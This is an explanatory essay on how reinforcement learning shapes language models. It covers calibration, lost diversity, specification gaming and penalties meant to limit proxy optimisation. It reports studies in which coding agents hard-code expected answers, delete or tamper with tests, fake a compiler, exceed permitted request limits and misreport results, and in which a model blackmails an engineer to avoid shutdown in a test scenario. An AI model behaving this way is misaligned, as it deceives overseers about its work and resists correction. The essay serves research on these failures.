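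Most of the calibration gain in Damani and colleagues' study came from the reward rather than from prompting the model to analyse its uncertainty. Adding that prompt to the ordinary reward-trained model reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the model trained on the combined reward had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis. But the combined-reward model's error on unfamiliar datasets was still large, at 0.21, and it sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right.

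### How often do current models guess?

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures guessing on 3,000 factual questions. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully right, including partial answers and refusals. In the firm's figures from autumn 2026, this rate varies widely between leading models.

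| Model and effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 4% |

These figures do not isolate a cause, because the models differ in pretraining, rewards and how their developers taught them to decline questions, and the firm did not compare them with versions that had no reward training. The rate also depends on the effort setting, and Gemini 4 Carbon's was only 4% at medium effort. The low rates do show that a leading model can guess less than half the time when it lacks the answer.

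A model can also have a high hallucination rate while making few errors overall. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second in accuracy on these questions, behind Claude Fable 5.2. Fable's accuracy was 79%, and its net score, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, was 67. It was therefore wrong on about 12% of all questions, but its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get right, was about 57%. A cautious model with 60% right and 2% wrong would have a hallucination rate of 5% but a lower net score of 58. If each error subtracted 3 points instead of 1, the cautious model would score 54 and Fable 43.

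Some leaderboards have begun to discourage guessing. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on this test counts for 10% of the firm's main index and avoiding hallucination counts for 5%. Suppose a model can answer 60% of the questions and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. Guessing them all would add 0.8 points to its score for accuracy and take away 5 for hallucination.

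### Why do the outputs become more alike?

Checking whether two answers agree can detect uncertainty only if an unsure model gives different answers. Right-or-wrong rewards tend to remove that variation. Suppose the right answer to a certain kind of question is A in 70% of cases and B in 30%, and the model cannot tell which case it has. If it answers A with probability x, its average reward is 0.7x + 0.3(1 − x). This is 0.58 if the model matches the true proportions and 0.70 if it always answers A. *SanSi* points out that such a reward is largest when all the probability is on one option.

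Variety can shrink even among answers that are equally good. Suppose a model gives one right answer 50% of the time, another right answer 25% of the time and a wrong answer 25% of the time. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, each answer's score inside the model changes in proportion to

(its probability) × (its reward − the average reward).

The average reward is 0.75, so the first answer's score rises by 0.125 and the second's by 0.0625. The gap between them widens in favour of the more common right answer, although both receive the same reward. On average, this stops once the model no longer gives the wrong answer, but chance differences in which answers it samples can still favour one right answer over the other.

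*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures the loss as a fall in entropy, the model's uncertainty about its next word. Without measures to protect it, entropy fell sharply early in training. In the runs studied, performance roughly followed the formula b − a × exp(H), where H is the entropy and a and b are fitted constants. The formula implies that a model gains accuracy by losing entropy, and that its performance can rise no higher than b − a, the value at zero entropy. Limiting the updates on certain words kept entropy higher and improved the results.

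Training on human preferences has a similar effect. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) found that it reduced the variety of outputs compared with supervised training on example answers, but also helped the models handle unfamiliar inputs.

Different models can also converge on the same answers. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most answers fell into two clusters, a larger one that compared time to a river and a smaller one that compared it to a weaver. Reward training may contribute, but the models also share much of their pretraining data, and the comparison does not separate the two causes.

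A model can lose variety without harm when a question has only one right answer, and much of a pretrained model's variety consists of mistakes. Kalai and colleagues (2025) cite theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or miss some valid ones. Losing variety is harmful when people want several good answers, such as story ideas or the possible diagnoses of an illness. For these cases, *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) proposes training models to reason about a distribution of answers, because the usual objective rewards only samples that score well on average.

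### Have the other answers disappeared?

Many developers add a penalty based on how far the model moves from the original, measured by KL divergence. The ideal result of this training multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the total to 1, where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose four answers start at 25% each, and one has a reward of 1.0 while the others have 0.9. If β is 0.1, the highest-reward answer rises to 48% and the entropy falls from 2 bits to 1.83. If β is 0.02, that answer rises to 98% and the entropy falls to 0.17 bits.

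A tiny difference in reward can therefore remove almost all the variety in a model's outputs. But anyone who knew the rewards and β could recover the original probabilities exactly by dividing by the same factors. Real training only approximates the ideal result, so the recovery is not exact in practice. Gans uses this idealised description to argue that preference training improves a model for one stable objective but makes it less flexible when people's objectives vary.

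More direct evidence that the alternatives remain comes from *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which asked models to write several responses with a probability for each, instead of writing one. In creative writing, this raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 without retraining. The models still had other answers available that the usual prompt had failed to draw out. They may still have lost some answers, since the study compared ways of prompting a model and did not list every answer it could give before training.

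### Can reward training put solutions out of reach?

A model that solves a problem with probability p in one attempt solves it at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Suppose a base model, one without reward training, solves an easy problem 30% of the time and a hard one 1% of the time. After reward training, it solves the easy one 90% of the time and never solves the hard one. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model solves 45% on average and the base model 15.5%. With ten attempts, the base model solves slightly more, 53% to the trained model's 50%. With 500 attempts, the base model solves nearly all of them and the trained model still solves 50%.

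Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* In mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, reward-trained models solved more problems than their base models when given few attempts, but fewer when given many. In one comparison, a base model and its trained version each had 1,024 attempts at each of 30 problems from a mathematics competition. Only the base model solved 13% of the problems, and the trained model solved none that the base model missed. On 500 other problems, with 128 attempts each, the trained model did solve a few that the base model missed (1.0%), but the base model solved more that the trained model missed (3.6%).

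One objection is that a model given many attempts can reach the right answer by luck. The answers in that competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that base models often reach right answers through faulty reasoning. When they required the reasoning to be right as well, the trained models did better than the base models. However, luck cannot easily explain the results in programming, because a random program almost never passes a good set of tests. Yue and colleagues also read some of the base models' solutions to hard problems and found that some of them used sound reasoning.

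The length of training and the range of tasks also matter. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual on a mixture of mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The trained model solved some problems that the base model failed no matter how many attempts it was given. *The Invisible Leash* (2025), by Wu, Xuan and colleagues, reported that models gained some solutions but generally lost more. The two results are compatible because the balance between gains and losses depends on the tasks, the training method and how much room the base model leaves for improvement.

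A model that fails every attempt at a problem may still be able to solve it. If training cuts the chance of solving a hard problem from 1% to 0.01%, 500 attempts will usually find nothing, but 50,000 will almost certainly succeed. A language model assigns every possible text some probability, however small, so these experiments measure how many attempts it now takes to find a solution. The difference between a rare solution and a lost one hardly matters to a user who can make only ten attempts, but it matters a great deal to a developer who wants to train the model further, because reinforcement learning can reward only the solutions that turn up.

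Yue and colleagues compared particular models with their own base versions on a fixed set of problems, so their results do not set an upper limit on what reward-trained models can do. A newer system can start from a stronger base model, train on more kinds of problem and work for longer on each. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that its model, built with pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment work, scored 98% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark and has helped to solve long-open problems in mathematics.

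Narrowing a model's choices at each step can even help it solve long problems that it could rarely solve before. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps and a base model gets each one right half the time, so it completes the whole proof about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate at each step to 95%, the model completes the proof 36% of the time, even though the base model could already produce every kind of step it uses.

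## How is the loss connected to specification gaming?

A system can game a specification only if the proxy scores a fake solution at least as high as a real one. In every case, therefore, the proxy fails to record a distinction between the two. Cases differ in whether the system itself represents that distinction.

Suppose two pupils simplify 16/64 to 1/4. One copies the answer from a neighbour. The other crosses out the 6s, which happens to give the right answer, and does the same with 19/95 and 26/65. Both get full marks, although neither has shown that they can simplify fractions. The copier knows that the teacher doesn't want copying, while the other pupil thinks this is how fractions work. Moving the desks apart stops the copying but doesn't help the other pupil, who needs to see an example such as 12/24, where crossing out the 2s gives 1/4 instead of 1/2.

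AI systems can reach a high score by either route. In an early case, an agent playing a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting bonus points and never finished the race. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, points out that this agent had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented or how people meant it to be played. It couldn't have known that it was gaming anything. Modern language models have learned a lot about what people want, so they may resemble the copier more often. Shortcut learning in image networks can take either form, since some networks represent the right feature but don't use it, while others hardly represent it.

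### Four levels of exploitation

Wang and colleagues sort exploits by what they act on, and expect systems to move up the levels as they become more capable.

At the feature level, a system exaggerates surface traits that tend to accompany high scores, such as length or agreement with the user. Wahi reports that a revised prompt raised the share of explanations that an AI judge passed from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had adopted vocabulary the judge rewarded, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

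At the representation level, a system skips the work that an answer is supposed to require. For example, a model may guess an answer and then write a plausible derivation. Wang and colleagues describe a test for this, in which researchers erase a reasoning step's information from the model. If the answer stays the same, the model probably wasn't relying on that step.

Evaluator-level exploits take advantage of what the scorer does not check. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave models a set of data-entry tasks, one of which had an empty description file. One model read the scoring code, saw that it checked only the format of each answer, and invented a summary of an article that did not exist.

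Finally, environment-level exploits change the tests, records or other channels through which people observe the result. In another of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' settings, a customer-service model was supposed to send every customer a link for rating its performance. It could improve its average rating by sending the link less often to angry customers.

The level of an exploit doesn't show which pupil the system resembles. Flattery is a feature-level exploit, yet Wang and colleagues cite evidence that larger models flatter more because they are better at inferring what the user believes, not because they know less. Conversely, a system that interferes with a test may not be trying to cheat. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that Google's coding agent deleted the testing script in six cases, apparently because it had learned to clean up after itself. Its solutions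 were correct in all six.

### How often do coding agents pass tests without doing the task?

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests in existing programming benchmarks to contradict the written instructions. They told the models to follow the instructions, but a solution could pass only by violating them. When the change was a single wrong expected value, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks that involved repairing real software and 2.9% of the short algorithm problems.

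Gabor and colleagues found much less gaming when an honest solution could pass the tests. On 145 clearly specified problems, the three companies' coding agents wrote the expected answers into their programs between 0% and 2.1% of the time. On nine other problems, whose tests rejected some valid answers, the agents did so in two, three and four cases. Nine problems are too few for a precise rate, but the contrast is large. ImpossibleBench measures what a model does when an honest solution cannot pass, so its figures don't estimate how often models game ordinary tests.

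Opportunity also affects how often a model games its objective. METR found that OpenAI's o3 model gamed 0.7% of its runs on one collection of tasks, and did so more than 43 times as often on another. The model could see the entire scoring function in the second collection, which may have prompted the gaming, although those tasks were also harder. On one task it eventually gamed every run.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studied larger projects. Agents built 30 systems, from small data parsers to an operating system, and could check their work against visible tests of individual features. Hidden tests combined the same features in ways that the specification already required. The agents reached nearly full marks on the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. The gap between the two scores tended to be larger in bigger projects. The table shows three of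 the systems.

| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler that looked up stored answers | 97% | 0% |
| Genuine compiler from earlier in the same run | 53% | 43% |
| Database with features that did not work together | 100% | 35% |

The compiler is supposed to translate programs into a form a computer can run. The counterfeit compiler recognised the visible test programs and returned outputs the agent had computed beforehand with a real compiler. The search procedure kept whichever version scored highest on the visible tests, so it discarded the genuine compiler in favour of the counterfeit.

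The database looked just as good on the visible tests, but Zhao and colleagues do not think the agent was deliberately gaming them. The agent had written separate code for each feature, without the shared structure that a combined query needs. Failures of this general kind were far more common than deliberate exploits.

A gap between visible and hidden test results is weak evidence about how a program got its score. A genuine attempt with an ordinary bug can pass the visible tests and fail a hidden one. Hidden tests can also miss a bad solution, as they did in three cases in EvilGenie, where a heuristic that didn't solve the general problem passed every test.

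### Does training on the score cause the gaming?

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models, each a model before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. In every pair, the later model gamed more often across the eight settings, with relative increases from 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, perhaps because much of the training involved code. Some of the increase may reflect greater ability, because the earlier models sometimes made too little progress on a complicated task to game it.

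A more controlled experiment supports a causal role for the reward. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, trained a small language model on tasks where breaking a stated rule earned more than any permitted strategy. In one task, the model did computing jobs with a limit on requests to an outside service. Training increased the real work it completed, partly because it exceeded the limit. In another, the model had to repair software and report test results. Its reported score approached the maximum while the repair work declined.

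The reward in the first task measured the work accurately and left out only whether the model had permission. Training on it could therefore make the model more capable and less obedient at the same time. Even when reward and rules conflicted in only a quarter of the training tasks, the model came to benefit from breaking the rule in 97.9% of its attempts at one kind of task.

### Do the models recognise that this is unintended?

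METR asked o3 whether one of its plans to game a task followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, it reliably said that its exploits were what the user wanted, so it didn't answer "no" about every exploit. These answers show that o3 could distinguish gaming the task from following the user's intention when asked, but not that it used this distinction when it chose the plan.

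Changing the instructions gives stronger evidence, because a few sentences can hardly teach a model to make a difficult distinction, though they can tell it how to act on one it already makes. Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-5 algorithm problems with contradictory tests and told it to pass them all without modifying them, and it gamed 92% of the problems. When they told it to stop and explain if a test was flawed, the rate fell to 1%. So GPT-5 must already have been able to recognise the flaws. The same change reduced o3's rate from over 85% to 33%.

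Some models also gamed less when they could end a task by flagging it for a person. Zhong and colleagues offered this option on software repairs with contradictory tests. It cut gaming from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

A model that games a task after being told not to may still know the difference between gaming the task and solving it as intended. METR told o3 not to cheat, or to solve the task in the intended way, and it still planned to game the task in most runs. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench Reward Hacking Results*, a one-week student project, also found that clearer instructions made no difference, and o3 gamed all ten runs. An instruction that described the situation more fully reduced this to three in ten. So whether a model uses what it knows can depend on small details of the prompt.

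When a model seems not to have built the right thing at all, researchers can add tests that require it. Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined several features. On the database task, the gap between visible and hidden scores fell from 35 percentage points to 9, which suggests that the agent could write a better database but its original tests had not required one. But on the compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points. The extra tests placed conflicting demands on code whose parts depended closely on one another, and the agent struggled to satisfy them all.

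### Why the remedies differ

If a system can tell a counterfeit solution from a real one, a developer can try to make the counterfeit impossible or make it earn less reward. Shen subtracted one point from the reward whenever the model broke a stated rule. On 32 unfamiliar tasks, a model trained this way finished the work without a violation 89.1% of the time, compared with 53.1% for a model trained only on the task reward. Both models completed all the real work, so the penalty reduced violations without making the model less capable.

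In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, hiding the tests reduced successful gaming almost to zero, but the models also did worse on the original, honest tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved honest performance and prevented tampering, but it didn't stop exploits that didn't alter the tests. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a language model, describes another approach. The model's developers had a separate agent search the training environments for exploits, fixed those it found, and repeated the process until it found no more.

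That result covers only exploits that the searching agent can reach. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) adds that some shortcuts depend on how an agent chooses to gather information while it works, so developers cannot remove them all by fixing the environment in advance. Passing the tests does not show whether the agent wrote the program or found it somewhere.

Developers who punish only the gaming they detect also reward gaming that escapes detection. METR therefore suggests using a detected exploit to repair the scoring function instead of punishing the model for it.

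None of this helps a system that never learned the distinction. It needs examples in which the counterfeit and the real solution get different marks, like 12/24 for the pupil who crosses out digits, and it may also need more ability. More demanding tests closed most of the gap for the database but widened it for the compiler, so a developer should find out which problem a system has before choosing a remedy.

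### Does learned gaming spread?

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a number puzzle that a model could either solve or game by changing the puzzle or its checker. Only two of eight models learned to game it through reinforcement learning alone. Before repeating reinforcement learning on models that had not learned to do so, the researchers trained them on about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model. They had kept every solution that passed the checker, and 1.2% of those had gamed the puzzle. After reinforcement learning, one model that had not gamed the puzzle before did so more than 96% of the time. Others hardly changed, including a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

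The filter checked only whether each solution passed, so it could not remove the cheats. When Khalifa and colleagues removed them by checking the answers directly, the same model almost never gamed the task after reinforcement learning and solved about 78% of the puzzles, its best result in any condition they tried.

The gaming also spread to ordinary programming problems. Among one model's solutions that passed the visible tests, an AI judge classed 3% as gaming before any of this training and 38% after it. The model had learned to disable the checker in the puzzles, but in the new problems it copied expected answers into its code, so it had learned something more general than a single trick. Khalifa and colleagues did not test whether it also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to scores.

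Earlier work at Anthropic had found that learning to game tests could lead a model to misbehave in other settings. Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the experiment in *Shallow Beliefs* with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong. They measured misbehaviour in invented scenarios, such as one where the model could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a system to monitor it. Misbehaviour rose as the model learned to game the tests. It did not rise in runs where the model never learned to game them, and it was also low in models trained on a repaired version of the problems.

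They then added a note to the training prompt saying that gaming the tests was acceptable in this case. The model still learned to game them, but its scores for other misbehaviour stayed close to those of models that had never learned to do so. The reward was the same with and without the note, so reward alone cannot explain why gaming the tests leads to other misbehaviour. The effect seems to depend partly on whether the model treats gaming as a violation. If so, a system that cannot tell it is gaming may be less likely to develop other misbehaviour as a result, though nobody has tested this directly.

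Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the model the same message in advance by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented gaming as useful to developers. The model then spoke approvingly of gaming and defended that view in debate. Yet after it learned to game the tests, it scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misbehaviour, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had received neither the documents nor the note. A model's stated view of gaming is thus a poor predictor of what it will learn from gaming. The note's benefit is also uncertain, because another group repeated the original experiment and found no benefit.

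### What does a score still tell us once it is a target?

Gaming makes a score less informative even when the observer knows it is happening. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) explains why this loss grows with the stakes. In its model, each person has a natural level, the score they would get if nothing depended on it, and a gaming ability, which determines how easily they can raise their score above that level. The observer sees only the score and wants to infer the natural level.

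In a simple version of the model, a person with natural level η and gaming ability γ pays a cost of (a − η)²/(2γ) to get a score of a. They gain s times the observer's estimate of their natural level, so s measures the stakes. If each extra point of score raises that estimate by β, the person's best choice is

a = η + sβγ.

The observer knows this and discounts the score accordingly. If natural level and gaming ability are independent and the best estimate is a straight-line function of the score, β equals the share of the variation in scores that comes from natural levels:

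β = Var(η) / (Var(η) + s²β² Var(γ)).

The table gives the solutions when both variances are 1.

| Stakes (s) | Rise in the estimate per point of score (β) | Standard deviation of the points gained by gaming | Share of score variation due to natural level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 2 | 20% |
| 30 | 0.1 | 3 | 10% |

As the stakes rise, people add more points by gaming, even though the observer gives each point less weight. A high score could then come from a high natural level or from skill at gaming, and the observer can't tell which. If everyone had the same gaming ability, they would all add the same number of points, and the observer could subtract that number without losing any information.

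Frankel and Kartik also show that the effect reverses if the observer cares about gaming ability. A firm that wants to hire someone to push its website up the search rankings learns more from a candidate's own website if the candidate had a lot to gain from a high ranking.

SpecBench shows that a targeted score can reveal very little about AI systems. Stronger and weaker models scored almost the same on the visible tests but very differently on the hidden tests. The visible score no longer indicated which model had built the better program, because the weaker models fell short mainly in ways the visible tests did not measure.

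### School tests

The best way to measure this kind of inflation is to give people a second test that nobody has prepared them for. Daniel Koretz and colleagues did this in a large American school district for *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing on Achievement* (1991). When the district replaced one standardised test with a similar one, the average mathematics score of third-grade pupils fell by about half a school year. Over the next four years, it climbed back to roughly where it had been. The researchers then gave the old test to a sample of classes, and these pupils scored about half a year lower on it than earlier pupils had.

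The first fall could be explained by the new test being harder, but that would not explain why later pupils did worse on the old one. Teachers seem to have prepared pupils for whichever test the district was using, in ways that carried over poorly even to a similar test. The average score therefore overstated what pupils had learned. Scores might still have ranked schools correctly if every school's were inflated by the same amount, but a parent comparing one year with another would have been misled.

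### AI evaluations

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in older versions of Anthropic's Claude models. These models sometimes behaved badly in a test of fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on cases like those in the test improved the models' test scores but not their results on separate audits of their behaviour. Training them instead to advise people facing ethical dilemmas cut misbehaviour on the test to about zero.

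Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a summary of the work, reports that training on good responses reduced the rate of blackmail from 22% to 15%, while training on versions of those responses that included ethical reasoning reduced it to 3%. It also reports that 3 million tokens (short pieces of text) of advice data had the same effect as 85 million tokens of data that imitated the test.

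If developers trained the model on close copies of the test, a low rate of blackmail therefore shows mainly that the model has learned to handle such cases. The low rate is better evidence of how the model behaves in general when the training was quite different from the test, because the model was not directly taught the behaviour being tested.

Benchmarks of ability raise a related problem. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* proposed testing models on tasks that people regularly do at work, partly because existing benchmarks all seemed to share the same limitations. If two models tied on an index that combines many benchmarks, but one did much better on these work tasks, the index would not show that difference.

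The difference would show that equal scores on the index do not guarantee equal performance at work. It would not show that the weaker model's developer had trained it to do well on benchmarks, or that any gaming had occurred. The index might simply leave out skills that the work requires, such as picking out the most important findings, and two models can have the same overall score with different strengths. If all the tasks came from one employer, another employer might find a smaller gap or the opposite ranking. To look for gaming, one could test both models on new questions of the same kind and difficulty as those in the benchmarks. If one model's scores fell much more than the other's, its old scores were probably inflated. If neither model's scores fell much, the gap at work would more likely come from something the benchmarks never measured.

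## Can the needed information be kept or recovered?

The data processing inequality implies that no processing of a proxy can restore information it never carried. A remedy must therefore bring in another source of information about the goal, protect an existing source, or optimise the proxy less strongly. If a trained system still holds the information, developers may only need to retrain its last layer, make it keep certain distinctions readable during training, or reward it for reporting its confidence honestly. Otherwise, they can keep the system close to behaviour they already trust, treat the proxy as evidence about the goal, add measurements, or keep some evidence out of the optimisation.

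### Staying close to trusted behaviour

In RLHF, developers usually add a KL penalty, which limits the optimisation pressure and gives training a second source of information: the model as it was before reward training. That model learned from human writing what an ordinary answer looks like, which a reward model may represent poorly.

Wahi gives a limit on the damage. If the proxy's error always lies within a range of width M, moving the model d nats from the original changes the average error by at most M√(d/2). When the proxy and the true reward both run from 0 to 1, M can be as large as 2. A move of 0.02 nats then changes the average error by at most 0.2. A move of half a nat allows a change of 1, which is a very weak limit, and reward training can move a model by 10 nats.

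Distance is also a crude guide to harm because it ignores direction. In Wahi's example, a model starts out equally likely to give any of three worthless answers, and the proxy gives a point only to the second. Moving the model 0.28 nats towards the first answer lowers the average proxy score from 0.33 to 0.15, while moving it only 0.013 nats towards the second raises the score to 0.40.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that the usual penalty compares actions one step at a time. Suppose a controller turns a dial one notch up or down at each step with equal probability, and a new controller turns it up 60% of the time. At each step, their action distributions differ by only 0.02 nats. After 100 steps, the new controller's dial is 20 notches higher on average, which is twice the standard deviation of the old one's position.

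They therefore penalise changes in how often the policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. They also replace KL divergence with χ² divergence, which grows much faster when something rare becomes common. χ² divergence is the average of (new frequency / old frequency) − 1 under the new policy. If training turns a one-in-a-million answer into a one-in-a-thousand answer, the KL divergence is 0.006 nats and the χ² divergence is 1.0.

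Their theorem measures the proxy and the true reward in standard deviations under the starting policy. If the two have a correlation of r there, and the new policy raises the average proxy reward by P, the true reward rises by at least

(P − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r.

If r is 0.8 and P is 1, the theorem guarantees a rise of 0.19 when χ² is 2, but allows a fall of 0.25 when χ² is 4. The guarantee covers only policies that limit themselves to things the starting policy sometimes does.

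Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties on five tasks. In one task, self-driving cars had to shorten everyone's journey, and the proxy was average speed. Cars trained on the proxy alone blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. The table gives the true reward, where higher is better.

| Task | Starting policy | Proxy alone | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
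|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, penalising visits is the same as penalising answers, so only the change from KL to χ² matters. In the insulin task, the proxy emphasised the cost of insulin, while the true reward measured the patient's health. The χ² penalty still closed 86% of the gap between the starting policy and one trained on the true reward. The information about health must have come largely from the starting policy, which already kept glucose levels much closer to the healthy range than the proxy-trained policy did. In the pandemic task, where the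 proxy omitted the political damage from restrictions, the same penalty closed only 11% of the gap.

Laidlaw and colleagues report results for each method at the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. This is a weakness because a developer who has only the proxy cannot choose the penalty strength that way. The stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues has a similar problem, since it needs a reliable upper bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward.

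### Choosing at random from the better options

Quantilisation, which the researcher Jessica Taylor proposed, limits optimisation pressure by not always choosing the option that scores highest on the proxy. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrates the danger of maximising a proxy with an agent whose objective is to make money on the stock market, even if it crashes the market. A quantiliser starts from a trusted distribution of plans, such as those human traders might make, ranks them by the proxy, and picks one at random from the top share q.

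When an agent picks at random from the top fraction q of a trusted distribution of plans, no plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was, so expected harm rises by at most the same factor. If one human plan in a million would crash the market, an agent that picks from the top 1% has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of crashing it, whereas a maximiser might crash it every time.

Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem shows how good the proxy must be. Picking from the top fraction q gives a χ² divergence of 1/q − 1. The table assumes proxy scores follow a bell curve and the agent makes a single choice.

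| Share of options kept | Rise in average proxy score (standard deviations) | Correlation that guarantees an improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | Above 0.60 |
| 10% | 1.75 | Above 0.81 |
| 1% | 2.67 | Above 0.96 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | Above 0.994 |

A weaker correlation doesn't mean that the agent will do harm, only that the correlation alone cannot rule it out.

Demski and Garrabrant ask where the trusted distribution comes from and how anyone would estimate its expected error. They also warn that lowering q can seem to improve performance until the method suddenly fails. Suppose 1% of plans are disastrous and also have the highest scores. The agent picks a disastrous plan 10% of the time if q is 10%, half the time if q is 2%, and every time if q is 1%, while its average score keeps rising. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) left open whether an agent could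 set such a threshold for itself as it learns about its environment. Demski and Garrabrant add that a quantilising agent may have no reason to build successors that also quantilise.

Caution also means missing opportunities. If one human plan in a billion would cure a disease, picking from the top 1% finds it at most once in 10 million attempts. Marklund and colleagues say that KL penalties and early stopping also miss opportunities, and they regard reducing the risk without losing capability as an open problem.

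### Treating the proxy as evidence

People write a proxy with particular situations in mind, so it is better evidence about their goal in those situations than in others. Inverse reward design, a method proposed in 2017 by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, therefore infers the intended goal from both the proxy and the setting in which the designer developed it.

Suppose a designer develops a proxy for a garden robot using only gardens without ponds. The robot would have behaved the same way in those gardens whether ponds were harmless or disastrous, so the proxy is no evidence that ponds are safe. If crossing a pond saves 4 points but has a 10% chance of losing 100, the robot should go round, whereas if the chance is 1%, it should cross. That probability has to come from someone's prior beliefs about what the designer might want, because the proxy can't supply it, so the method is only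 as good as those beliefs.

*All I know is Goodhart* argues that merely expecting a Goodhart effect is useful information. It treats the true value of a plan as its proxy score plus an unknown error. If opposite errors are equally likely, they cancel out, and the agent does best by maximising the proxy. But people rarely believe that opposite errors are equally likely. For example, a nail factory owner whose proxy counts straight pieces of metal may want real nails, but nobody wants what the opposite error would imply, which is twice the number of pieces minus the number of real nails. Someone who expects a Goodhart effect believes the plan with the highest score is worse than some default, such as carrying on as before, and an agent can take that belief into account.

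Suppose the default scores 0, plan A scores 10 and plan B scores 9.5, with independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10. Learning that A is worse than the default cuts A's expected value from 10 to 0.8 and raises the default's from 0 to 9.2. B's stays at 9.5, so the agent now picks B. A comment on the essay makes this objection in general terms, saying that the agent will find another plan that also exploits the proxy. If B had the same error as A, its expected value would fall to 0.3. The agent therefore needs to know which plans are likely to fail together, which is much more than knowing that Goodhart's law exists.

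Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, prepare for the worst case instead. They consider every true reward that has a correlation of r with the proxy under the starting policy, and train the agent to do as well as possible under whichever of these would be worst for it. In the units of the earlier theorem, the change in true reward is then at least

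rP − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²).

This formula gives the exact worst case, so its guarantee is never weaker than the earlier one. With r = 0.8, P = 1 and χ² = 2, it guarantees a rise of 0.20 instead of 0.19. But both formulas are positive in the same cases, when P² > (1 − r²)χ², so the new one doesn't guarantee improvement in any additional cases.

The table compares this method with the χ² penalty of Laidlaw and colleagues. The last two columns show the worst case on a scale where the starting policy scores zero.

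| Task | True reward at start | True reward, χ² penalty | True reward, worst-case method | Worst case, χ² penalty | Worst case, worst-case method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Chatbot | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |
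| Watering tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |

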